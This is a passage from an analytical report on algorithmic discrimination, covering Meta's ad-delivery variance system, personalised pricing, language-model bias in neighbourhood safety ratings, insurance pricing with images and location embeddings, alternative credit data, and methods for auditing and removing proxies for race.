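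But VRS also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. This is called levelling down, because the audience becomes more equal without anyone gaining access. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advertisement's budget differently, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS, so the lower reach and higher cost under VRS are due at least partly to Meta's design.

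The targets also left gaps. Variance was calculated from views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a gender variance of zero. Each advertisement also counted equally, however many views it received. In a sample of political advertisements, the most-viewed 19% received 79% of all views, so Meta could in principle have met the 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that VRS considers only race and gender, not disability or national origin. It does not consider income or education either.

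Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, where it seems to have had less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as a job or credit offer, its audience was still 55–60% Black. They tested only this advertisement, but the result suggests that Meta applied looser limits where no court required them.

It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice said the settlement, and with it the court's oversight, would end on 27 June 2026. Meta's May 2026 rules still prohibit targeting housing ads by ZIP code and similar audiences, but they restrict advertisers' choices and do not mention VRS. If Meta has turned VRS off, landlords would see the same targeting options, but the audience their ads reach could again be skewed.

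### What firms can do with prices, and what they have done

Firms can also use personal data to decide what each customer pays. In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings on this practice, which they called surveillance pricing, based on documents from companies that supply pricing tools and advice. These companies had worked with at least 250 sellers, including grocery and clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements to set a price or choose which products to show first. The staff illustrated this with hypothetical customers and did not measure how much more anyone paid.

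Consumer Reports found that the US supermarket chain Kroger keeps profiles of its shoppers that include estimates of their income and education. This is stronger evidence than a sales brochure because a retailer had attached the estimates to real people. A shop could use such estimates to decide who gets which discounts, so two customers could pay different amounts for an item with the same shelf price. But the presence of an income estimate in a profile does not prove that it affected a price.

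Two older investigations did measure prices. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the office-supplies chain Staples showed different prices on its website depending on the visitor's estimated location. The main factor appeared to be whether a competitor had a shop nearby. Areas where the lower prices usually appeared had higher average incomes. In 2015 ProPublica found that the Princeton Review charged different prices for online tutoring by ZIP code, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price.

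Both investigations found price differences that correlated with income or race because the company set prices by location. Neither showed that the company had used income or race to set them, but customers who paid more were harmed just as much as if it had.

### When income-based prices help poorer buyers

Charging richer people more can help poorer ones. Suppose a product costs a shop $4. There are 100 richer customers who will pay up to $20 for it and 50 poorer ones who will pay up to $12. With a single price, the shop makes a profit of $1,600 by charging $20 and $1,200 by charging $12, so it will choose $20 and the poorer customers will go without. If the shop can tell the groups apart, it can sell to the poorer customers for $11 and make another $350, without anyone paying more than before.

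The result reverses if poorer customers have fewer alternatives. Suppose the richer customers have cars and can buy the product elsewhere for $12, while the poorer ones need it, have no other shop within reach and will pay up to $20. The best single price is now $12, which earns $1,200, while a price of $20 would earn $800. With personalised prices, the shop still charges the richer customers $12 but raises the price for the poorer ones to $20. The Staples prices fit this second case. A profit-seeking shop sets prices by how much customers will pay before they leave, and income is only a rough guide to that.

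Estimating income from neighbourhoods also sends some discounts to the wrong people. In the lending example with two racial groups, a shop that gave discounts to everyone in the poorer neighbourhood would include 30 high-income customers, all from group B, and miss 20 low-income customers in the better-off neighbourhood, all from group A. The segregation that made loans too expensive for high-income members of group B would get them a discount here. Auditors therefore need to know what a prediction is used for before they can tell whom its errors hurt.

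In an experiment with business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found that over 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the most profitable single price. Customers as a whole would still lose, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained. The number of people who benefit is therefore a poor measure of whether personalised pricing is good for customers overall, and it doesn't show whether those people have low incomes.

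### Language models as neighbourhood guides

Steering is the practice, traditionally by estate agents, of guiding home buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race. A chatbot that answers questions about where to live, walk or eat could have a similar effect, even with no advertiser or seller involved.

In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven language models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They identified each neighbourhood by name, coordinates or both, then compared the ratings with recorded violent crime and census data.

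Six of the models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates, but names made a large difference. The ratings based on names were generally lower where crime was higher, so they contained real information about crime. But in Los Angeles they were also lower in neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after the researchers controlled for crime and income. For two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini rated the second 1.14 points less safe. All seven models showed this penalty, though its size varied. In Chicago, the Black share of the population and the crime rate rise together too closely for the researchers to separate their effects.

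Recorded crime depends partly on where police patrol, so controlling for it might hide some bias or make bias appear where there is none. Nguyen and Lin therefore repeated parts of the analysis with homicides, which are nearly always recorded. The models' cautious outputs tracked homicide more closely than offences that police find through patrols. This makes it less likely that the models were simply reproducing policing patterns, although homicide figures also contain some bias.

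Hiding the neighbourhood's name would remove the penalty but also most of the accurate information about crime. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each neighbourhood's true crime ranking within its city, the ratings in Los Angeles still fell as the Hispanic share rose. The effect tended to be larger in models with better knowledge of the cities, so newer models will not necessarily have less of it, though seven models are too few to be sure of that trend. The study does not test whether anyone chose a home or a route because of a rating.

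Language models also leave places out of their recommendations. For *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) sent five models nearly a million requests for restaurant recommendations in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. The requests used 320 invented users of different ages, incomes, sexes and places of residence. On average, 31% of the recommended restaurants did not match any real local restaurant, and the models never mentioned 94% of the real ones.

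Invented restaurants were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and fewer graduates. But they were also more common in richer neighbourhoods once the researchers controlled for these factors, and income had no clear link with how many restaurants the models left out. The study therefore supports the claim that models describe some districts much more fully than others, but not the claim that they leave out poor districts.

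Chen and colleagues then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and asked them to pick ten. The models stopped inventing restaurants but still never picked 41.5% of those on the lists. Random picks would have included practically every restaurant at least once in 320 answers. A good guide should prefer some restaurants to others, so leaving some out is not bias in itself, but the omitted restaurants could lose customers if many people rely on the same few models.

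The recommendations also depended on the user's income. For users with household incomes of at least $200,000, the models chose restaurants where customers spent more than twice as much per visit as at those chosen from the same lists for users with incomes below $25,000. Matching recommendations to what people can afford may be useful, but when the researchers stated the same generous budget for everyone, the richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per visit than those recommended to the poorest. Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's income directly, but an assistant that inferred it from an address or earlier conversations could sort people in the same way without asking them.

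## Insurance and lending

Insurers have long used addresses to set prices, usually by grouping postal codes into zones and assuming that neighbours carry similar risks. In 2019 two researchers tested whether a picture of a customer's house could improve on the zones.

### House photographs and car accidents

Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019), in *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk*, took about 20,000 car insurance policies from a Polish insurer and looked up the addresses in Google's street and satellite images. Six annotators labelled the same 500 addresses by hand, and the four who agreed most closely divided up the rest. They recorded the type, age and condition of the house, the type and density of the buildings around it, and the quality of the street image. They also guessed the residents' wealth on a scale from 1 to 10.

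The insurer already had a model based on the driver, the car, past claims and the postal code. The researchers kept its predictions fixed and estimated only how much the house features should raise or lower them:

expected claims = insurer's prediction × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a house feature and each b is its estimated effect. The insurer's prediction is a fixed term, called an offset. The model assumes that claim counts follow a Poisson distribution, which suits rare events. Suppose the insurer expects 0.05 claims from a policy, and the type of house has a coefficient of 0.2. If nothing else changes the prediction, it rises to 0.05 × e^0.2, or 0.061. Because the offset is fixed, the coefficients measure only what the house features add to the insurer's prediction, and they would be close to zero if the features added nothing.

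Five of the seven features had statistically significant effects: the type, age and condition of the house, the type of neighbourhood, and the quality of the street image, which is a property of Google's photograph rather than of the house.

The study measures the improvement with the Gini coefficient, which shows how well a model ranks policies by risk. Suppose an insurer sorts its policies from the lowest predicted risk to the highest and divides them into four equal groups:

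| Group, by predicted risk | Share of all claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 60% |
| Highest | 40% | 100% |

The running total, plotted against the share of policies, forms a curve below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, and here it is 25%. If the model had put the two middle groups in the wrong order, the coefficient would be 20%. A ranking unrelated to claims would score about 0.

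The house features raised the average Gini coefficient from 38.2% to 40.1%. A model with no information about the customers scored about 30%, probably because policies that run longer produce more claims. The insurer's own variables together therefore added about 8 points, and the house features added nearly 2 more.

That gain is large but unstable. The researchers resampled the data 20 times, testing the models on 20% of the policies each time, and the house features helped in 18 of the 20 trials. With about 5 claims per 100 policies a year, each test sample contained at most about 200 claims, and the score of the model with no customer information ranged from 20% to 38%. The trials also reused the same policies, so 18 successes are much weaker evidence than they would be if the trials had used 20 different insurers. The researchers had merged each feature's categories into two before fitting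 the final model. If they chose the groupings after seeing the claims, the results would look more significant than they are.

The annotators' guesses about residents' wealth did not significantly predict accidents, but wealth may still be related to them. The annotators agreed less about wealth than about anything else they rated, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.69 for the type of house. The type and condition of the house may also have given the model some information about wealth.

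Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński warn that house features could act as proxies for ethnicity or religion, but they did not test this or measure discrimination. Their study showed that the pictures had some predictive value for this insurer, but it did not change anyone's premium. The researchers also point out that customers who give a company their address have not necessarily agreed to let it record what their house looks like.

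### Embeddings in home insurance

A neural network can now replace the annotators. In *A representation-learning approach for insurance pricing with images*, Blier-Wong, Lamontagne and Marceau (2023) made embeddings of Street View pictures of about 40,000 homes in Québec City. They started with networks trained on other images and, in the most thorough version, retrained them to predict each building's age, number of storeys and taxable value. They then added the embeddings to a simple pricing model that used the customer's age, the ages of the roof and building, and the amount of cover.

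The embeddings clearly improved predictions of how often homes would have sewer backups and other water damage. With retrained networks, the error measure fell by up to 1.3% for sewer backups and up to 0.4% for water damage. These gains are small, but claims depend mostly on chance, so even a good new variable removes little of the error. Results for theft, wind and fire were mixed, and predictions for hail usually got worse. The embeddings did not reliably improve predictions of the total number of claims and were of little use for predicting the cost of a claim.

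Unlike the Polish insurer's model, the pricing model had no variable for location, so some of the improvement may come from the neighbourhood rather than the house. For example, old sewers serve whole streets, and an embedding could capture a district's age from its architecture.

Adding the embeddings also made the building's age statistically insignificant for predicting water claims. An insurer might then drop a variable that customers understand and rely instead on unlabelled numbers. Those numbers also contain information about wealth, because the retrained networks had learned to predict property values. Blier-Wong and colleagues warn that image quality might be higher in wealthier neighbourhoods, which could also add information about wealth to the embeddings.

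Embeddings of coordinates are easier to use because the insurer needs no picture of the house. In *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling*, Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio (2025) trained an encoder much like SatCLIP on nearly 96,000 places in Europe, using satellite images and counts of shops, schools and other amenities. They then predicted the number of flood claims in 1,146 Belgian postal codes from 2015 to 2025. In a boosted-tree model, replacing latitude and longitude with embeddings reduced the error by about 2%. Severe floods in July 2021 dominated the data, but the embeddings still helped when the researchers excluded 2021.

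The claims data did not include the number of insured buildings in each postal code. The model may therefore have partly learned which postal codes have many buildings, which would not help an insurer set the premium for any one building. The test postal codes were also chosen at random, so many were next to postal codes in the training data.

Compared with using coordinates, the same embeddings reduced the error in predicting French house prices by 15% in the simplest model and 6% in boosted trees. An insurer that bought them to estimate flood risk would therefore also get information about local wealth. Holvoet and colleagues warn that embeddings finer than postal codes could pick up social and economic patterns and act as proxies when insurers use them to set prices.

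Some embeddings are built directly from social data. The encoder in *Geographic ratemaking with spatial embeddings* (2021) learned from Canadian census data, and its embeddings predicted home insurance losses better than conventional maps of risk. The paper suggests that others could apply the same embeddings to life insurance, election forecasts or crime rates. An insurer using them would struggle to argue that it had picked up residents' social circumstances by accident.

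### Roof condition and signs of wealth

Insurers also use pictures taken from aircraft, drones and satellites. According to Carrier Management (2026), they check for new garages, pools and piles of debris, and compare images from before and after a storm to decide which claims to inspect first. Image models turn the pictures into scores for roof condition or fire hazards, which can affect whether a customer gets cover and at what price.

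A damaged roof directly increases the risk of loss, because water gets in and wind can tear off loose tiles. But Blier-Wong notes that an image taken to assess a roof can also show expensive vehicles. If an insurer puts an embedding of the whole image into its pricing model, the model can use both the roof's condition and the vehicles. The insurer could instead use the image model only to measure a named variable, such as the share of the roof with missing tiles, and price on that alone. The variable would still be correlated with income, since repairs cost money, but the insurer could explain how it affects the risk and the owner could check it.

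Some marks on a roof may reflect the owner's budget more than the risk of a claim. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department looked into cancelled policies and found that the images often showed only discolouration, streaks or other cosmetic flaws (*Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery*). An insurer that drops customers over stains may exclude people who cannot afford to have a roof cleaned, without reducing its losses much.

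At least 14 states have now issued rules or guidance on insurers' use of aerial images. Kentucky expects images to be less than twelve months old and does not accept streaks alone as evidence of a worn-out roof, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) tells insurers to give owners time for repairs and let them dispute the images. It treats denying a claim based solely on blurred or outdated images as an unfair practice.

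These safeguards mainly address mistakes about individual houses. They would not reveal whether an image model makes more mistakes in some neighbourhoods, which Carrier Management identifies as a risk. Checking this would require comparing the model's scores with physical inspections in rich and poor districts.

There is less evidence about unequal handling of claims than about unequal prices. *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit filed in 2022, relies on a survey of about 800 homeowners in which Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork. The difference could reflect biased fraud screening, as the plaintiffs allege, but a survey cannot establish that the two groups' claims were otherwise alike.

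### Car insurance in minority neighbourhoods

The best-known study of prices by neighbourhood is ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. ProPublica worked with Consumer Reports to collect quotes in every ZIP code of four states for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The journalists compared her quotes with the average amount that all insurers had paid out per car in each ZIP code. They then compared mostly minority ZIP codes with others that had similar payouts, concentrating on the riskier areas.

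| State | Companies charging over 10% more in minority ZIP codes |
|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 |
| California | 8 of 21 |

In ProPublica's separate analysis of Chicago, only eight of the 34 Illinois companies had a gap above 10%. This may be partly because state law requires each insurer to charge the same price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. In California, the journalists used the state's category of "underserved" areas, which must also have low incomes and many uninsured drivers, so the California result does not separate race from income.

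In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, James Lynch (2017), then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected that the study compares the price for one driver with the average losses for all drivers. In his example, a driver costs an insurer $200 a year if she drives 10,000 miles and $100 if she drives 5,000, wherever she lives. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000. A teacher who drives 10,000 miles should pay $200 in either place. That price equals the average loss in the first ZIP code but is twice the average loss in the minority ZIP code, which would look like discrimination.

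The objection is sound in principle and could explain the results if drivers in minority areas drove less, or bought less cover, than drivers in other areas with the same average losses. Differences in cover cannot explain the California gaps, because the state's figures count payouts only up to the minimum level of cover. Lynch also objected that one insurer's losses may differ from the average for all insurers. ProPublica could check this for one company, Nationwide, whose loss figures appeared in a public filing. Using them increased the gap for its subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017) contains the journalists' full reply to Lynch.

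Regulators mostly sided with the industry. In slides for a meeting of state legislators, Lynch (2021) quotes California's insurance department on two unnamed companies. Both charged 25% more in underserved areas, but their losses there were 40% and 27% higher. The Missouri Department of Insurance found that areas with higher prices also had higher loss ratios, meaning insurers paid out a larger share of premiums in claims. It concluded that customers in those areas were not paying too much for their risk.

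The journalists and the regulators could both be right, because ProPublica studied the price for a safe driver, while a loss ratio covers all the drivers in an area. Suppose half the drivers in an area have expected claims of $100 a year, the other half have expected claims of $300, and everyone pays $180. The insurer loses money on the area, because average claims are $200, but the safe drivers still pay $80 more than their expected claims.

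The Missouri regulator also concluded that any pricing method based solely on geographic risk will separate customers substantially by race. Pricing with location embeddings is a finer-grained version of the same method. If the conclusion holds there too, making the embeddings more accurate will not remove the racial pattern.

### Prices in a city that bans pricing by neighbourhood

Washington, D.C., bars car insurers from setting prices by neighbourhood, which makes it a partial test of whether such a ban removes racial gaps. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, a report by the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, examined policies from 2019 to 2021. Insurers do not record race, so the department's consultants inferred it from customers' names and addresses. Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year, compared with $705 for white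 drivers.

The $326 gap shrank only to $271 after the consultants controlled for age, driving record, marital status, amount of cover and several other factors. They had no data on credit-based insurance scores, the value of the car, or discounts for home owners and graduates. Any of these could explain part of the remaining gap, and several are related to wealth. Prices were unequal despite a ban on pricing by neighbourhood, though the gap might have been larger without it.

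The department could also compare premiums with claims for about 238,000 of the policies:

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Losses per dollar of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |
| White | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |

Black drivers paid 44% more than white drivers, but their losses were 138% higher. This is strong evidence against the claim that insurers overcharged Black drivers as a group. NAMIC, an insurers' association, responded that the study used flawed methods and did not support a finding of unfair discrimination.

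The department does not believe that race itself makes anyone a riskier driver. It suggests that wealthier people more often have off-street parking and better roads, and can pay for small repairs without making a claim. These explanations are plausible, but the department did not test them. Drivers also differ within each group. More than 80% of drivers in every group made no claims, and a careful Black driver could still pay more because of their credit score or the lack of a home-owner discount.

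The method of inferring race adds some uncertainty because it uses addresses, which makes it more likely to label people as Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The figures therefore partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods, even though the insurers could not compare neighbourhoods when setting prices. None of the insurers reported checking whether their rating factors were correlated with race before using them.

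### Phone and device data in lending

Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński expected banks to follow insurers in using pictures of houses. Lenders also have reason to look for new data because many applicants have little or no credit history. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that US credit scores predict default less accurately for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally accurate for everyone would roughly halve the gaps in approval rates.

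Phone records can give lenders some of the information they lack about borrowers. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2020) predicted default from the call records of people who had received credit from a South American phone company. The fifth of borrowers with the highest predicted risk were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth with the lowest. The method worked about as well for people without credit histories, whom lenders cannot assess with ordinary credit scores.

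Data from a visit to a website can help predict whether a customer will default. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied over 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. Their model used information that the site recorded automatically or the customer typed in, such as device type, email provider and time of day. It ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau score and 73.6% for the two combined.

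One useful fact was whether a customer had an iPhone or an Android phone. Owning an iPhone is also one of the best single indicators of a high income. Device data can therefore help a careful person with no credit history get credit, but they can also make it harder to get for someone who bought a cheaper phone. Both studies cover only people who had already been offered credit, so the models may work less well for people whom lenders used to reject.

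### Education data and the dispute over Upstart

Upstart, a US company whose software approves and prices loans for banks, has used applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published results that Upstart had supplied. Its model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29% in every racial, ethnic and gender group tested. The conventional model used neither the additional data nor machine learning, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from education.

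In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. The group had requested quotes from Upstart for a $30,000 loan, changing only the imaginary applicant's college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. This is good evidence that the college affected the price, but the test used one imaginary applicant and very few colleges, so it cannot show how Black applicants fared overall.

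The centre, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Upstart then agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. Upstart also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. In reports published between 2021 and 2024, the firm found that the model approved Black applicants at substantially lower rates than white applicants. It also identified alternative versions that would narrow the gap. The final report recorded an impasse over how much predictive accuracy Upstart should have to give up to use one of these alternatives.

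The regulator's figures and the monitor's findings are compatible. Suppose a conventional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and a new model raises both rates by 27%, to about 51% and 25%. More people in both groups get loans, but the gap grows from 20 to 25 percentage points. The new model is clearly better for a Black applicant whom the old model would have refused, but it may still be hard to justify if an alternative is almost as accurate and has a smaller gap.

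A lender could limit the harm by using education or phone data only to reconsider people its ordinary model has rejected. Nobody would lose a loan because of their college or phone. The approval gap between groups could still grow, because the additional data might help more white applicants than Black ones. To find out, the lender would need to compare approvals and defaults by group.

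## Finding and removing proxy information

Blier-Wong describes a test that an insurer can use to check whether an embedding reveals a protected attribute. The insurer trains three models to predict a customer's group, using customers whose group it knows. The first model uses ordinary inputs such as age and city, the second uses the embedding, and the third uses both. The insurer then compares the models' accuracy on other customers.

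In the example of Northport and Southport, group B makes up 80% of customers in Northport's dense districts and Southport's spread-out ones, and 20% in the other two kinds of district. X is the city, and Z is a number that separates dense districts from spread-out ones.

| Inputs | R² for predicting the group |
|---|---|
| City (X) | 0 |
| Embedding (Z) | 0 |
| Both | 0.36 |

Testing only the embedding would miss the proxy.

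If the ordinary inputs and the embedding together predict the group better than the ordinary inputs alone, the embedding adds information about the group. If they do no better, deleting the embedding would not remove the information, because the ordinary inputs already contain it. The embedding may still make that information easier to use.

A model may fail to predict the group simply because it is too weak. For example, a tester who tried only linear regression on CartoVec's embeddings would have missed most of the information about education that a small neural network found.

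Recovering the group from an embedding doesn't prove that prices depend on the group. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers, one that reveals the group and one that measures flood risk, and the insurer charges 150 + 30 × the flood number. The test would recover the group perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would not change anyone's price.

### Comparing a permitted target with a forbidden one

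Some correlation with a forbidden attribute is hard to avoid. Where income and race are related, even an accurate income estimate will predict race to some extent. Coston therefore tests whether a score predicts its permitted target better than it predicts the forbidden attribute:

1. Choose a permitted outcome and a forbidden one, both with yes-or-no answers.
2. Using people left out of the training, convert the score into a probability for each outcome.
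3. Calculate each person's prediction error on both outcomes.
4. Test whether the errors on the forbidden outcome are larger by more than chance would explain.

Passing the test is evidence that the score predicts its target better, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. It ranked a random student with above-median grades above a random student without them 63% of the time, and a random white student above a random non-white student 89% of the time.

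The model also failed when the forbidden outcome was a family income in the highest of five categories, which about 8% of the students have. It ranked students from these families above others only 54% of the time, compared with 65% for students with high overall grades. Yet for 92% of students, its error was lower for income than for grades.

This result reveals little about income, because about 92% of students are not in the top category. Someone who knew nothing about the students could give each of them an 8% chance of being in it and be nearly right about most of them. The error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. These are the average errors from guessing without any information:

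Family income, always guessing 8%: −0.92 × log 0.92 − 0.08 × log 0.08 = 0.28

High grades, always guessing 50%: −log 0.5 = 0.69

A useless score would therefore seem to predict income better than it predicts grades. The race test has the same problem because 93% of the students are white. However, the 89% ranking figure is separate evidence that the model predicts race well. An auditor could avoid the problem by measuring, for each outcome, how much the score improves on a constant guess.

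### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Both tests require knowing who belongs to the group, and companies often don't have this information. US credit card and car-loan companies generally aren't allowed to ask applicants about race, except through voluntary questions for compliance checks (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, *Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2019). Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, 2024).

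US auditors therefore often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in area g. The sum covers every group r′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

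Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. Eastside is home to 2 of every 100,000 white Americans and 12 of every 100,000 Black Americans. For Westside, the figures are 6 and 1.

| Area | White | Black | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | 4.8 ÷ 6 = 80% |
| Westside | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 4 = 10% |

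The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this assumption would be wrong if, for example, Asian Americans named Kim were especially common in Los Angeles's Koreatown.

Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, tested BISG on a sample of 200,000 US small-business borrowers who had stated their race. Li chose the sample to match the country's racial make-up and assigned each person to the racial group to which BISG gave the highest probability.

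| Group | Correctly identified | Covered by the surname and location data |
|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 90% |
| Asian | 84% | 88% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 95% |
| Black | 68% | 95% |

About 31% of the people BISG labelled Black were not Black. The accuracy figures exclude people the data do not cover. The census list includes only surnames that more than 100 people share, and Li notes that many African and Eastern European names are missing.

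The errors also depend on neighbourhood income. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) compared BISG's predictions with the race that voters reported in North Carolina voter records. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. On average, the error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of neighbourhood income. The likely reason is that richer areas are more often mostly white, and BISG gives Black residents of such areas a low probability of being Black, such as the 10% for Westside in the worked example.

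This is a serious weakness for audits of income estimates. In the lending example with two racial groups, high-income members of group B paid more than members of group A with the same income. An audit that used BISG would tend to overlook high-income Black customers in mostly white areas, so it might misjudge how high-income Black customers fare.

Language models do better than BISG because they also use first names. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified 80% of Black voters in a North Carolina sample from their full names and counties, while BISG identified 53% from surnames and counties. Gemini's errors for Black voters had no statistically clear link with neighbourhood income. Dasanaike notes that North Carolina's voter file is online, so Gemini may have been trained on it, but the results were similar in Florida, whose file is harder to obtain. Any company with a customer list can also use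 these models to infer race cheaply and more accurately.

### How estimated labels distort an audit

An audit can be badly wrong even when its probabilities of group membership are correct. Chen and colleagues describe a lender with 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood, 70 of them from group A, and 100 in a poor one, 70 of them from group B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. If an auditor labels each applicant with the majority group of their neighbourhood, the rates appear to be 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

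Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly, so that each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 70% of a group A member and 30% of a group B member. This gives the correct gap of 40 points here, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. In the table's other two rows, the groups' approval rates differ by 10 points within each neighbourhood. The second row uses another of Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third reverses it.

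| Treatment within each neighbourhood | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group B favoured | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group A favoured | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In the last row, using probabilities hides part of the gap because it spreads each neighbourhood's approvals evenly over both groups. This method therefore understates the gap when a lender treats group B applicants worse than group A applicants in the same neighbourhood, which is the discrimination an auditor would most want to find. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that labels generally overstated the gap and probabilities tended to understate it.

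These differences can affect enforcement. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine against a large car-loan company. The case was controversial because the method tends to overstate disparities.

### The privacy cost of checking

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* describes an "apparent paradox" in which an insurer must know customers' protected attributes to stop its prices from depending on them. Collecting or estimating race for an audit creates the kind of label that people may have wanted to keep private, and some of the labels will be wrong.

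LinkedIn's system tries to measure differences between groups without labelling anyone. It calculates new BISG probabilities for each test, never stores them, and deletes all data about individual members afterwards. Encryption prevents both the testing team and the product team from seeing a member's probabilities alongside that member's results. The system also adds random noise to members' self-reported race, and members can opt out. Badrinarayanan and colleagues rejected an earlier design that would have stored the noisy answers, because the company would have kept deliberately false labels for real people.

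These safeguards make leaks and misuse by individual employees less likely, but they cannot stop a company from using the same names, addresses and formula to build a separate system that targets people. Opt-outs could also bias the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay. LinkedIn had a similar concern about members who chose to report their race, so it decided against relying only on them.

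An audit needs only group totals, whereas a company that wants to treat someone differently needs information about that person. Even without an audit, a pricing model can pick up a sensitive attribute from an embedding. There is therefore a good case for allowing estimates of the attribute in audits while withholding them from the people who set prices.

### Dropping variables

The simplest remedy is to delete the inputs that predict the attribute. In the group example, group A claims 100 and group B claims 200, while the insurer charges 120 in Hillside and 180 in Riverside. If the insurer deletes the embedding, everyone pays 150.

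Deleting an input fails when other inputs carry the same information, as happened with Facebook's Special Ad Audiences. Deleting individual numbers from an embedding is even less reliable. In the Northport and Southport example, the density number is uncorrelated with group membership, so an insurer that deleted only correlated inputs would keep it.

Dropping variables can also remove information about real differences in risk. In the flood example, deleting the embedding would make Hillside customers subsidise those on the flood plain.

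### Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to keep useful information in an embedding while removing the attribute. It trains an encoder together with two other networks. One predicts the permitted target from the embedding, and the other, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute. The encoder's loss is:

loss = error on the target − λ × adversary's error

The minus sign lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary predicts poorly, and λ sets the weight of this effect. The adversary keeps training too, so the encoder has to remove whatever information the adversary currently uses.

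Coston trained such a network on the law-school data with an adversary that predicted race. The table compares its predictions with those of the ordinary model.

| Correlation of the predictions with | Ordinary model | Trained against a race adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Overall grades | 0.27 | 0.21 |
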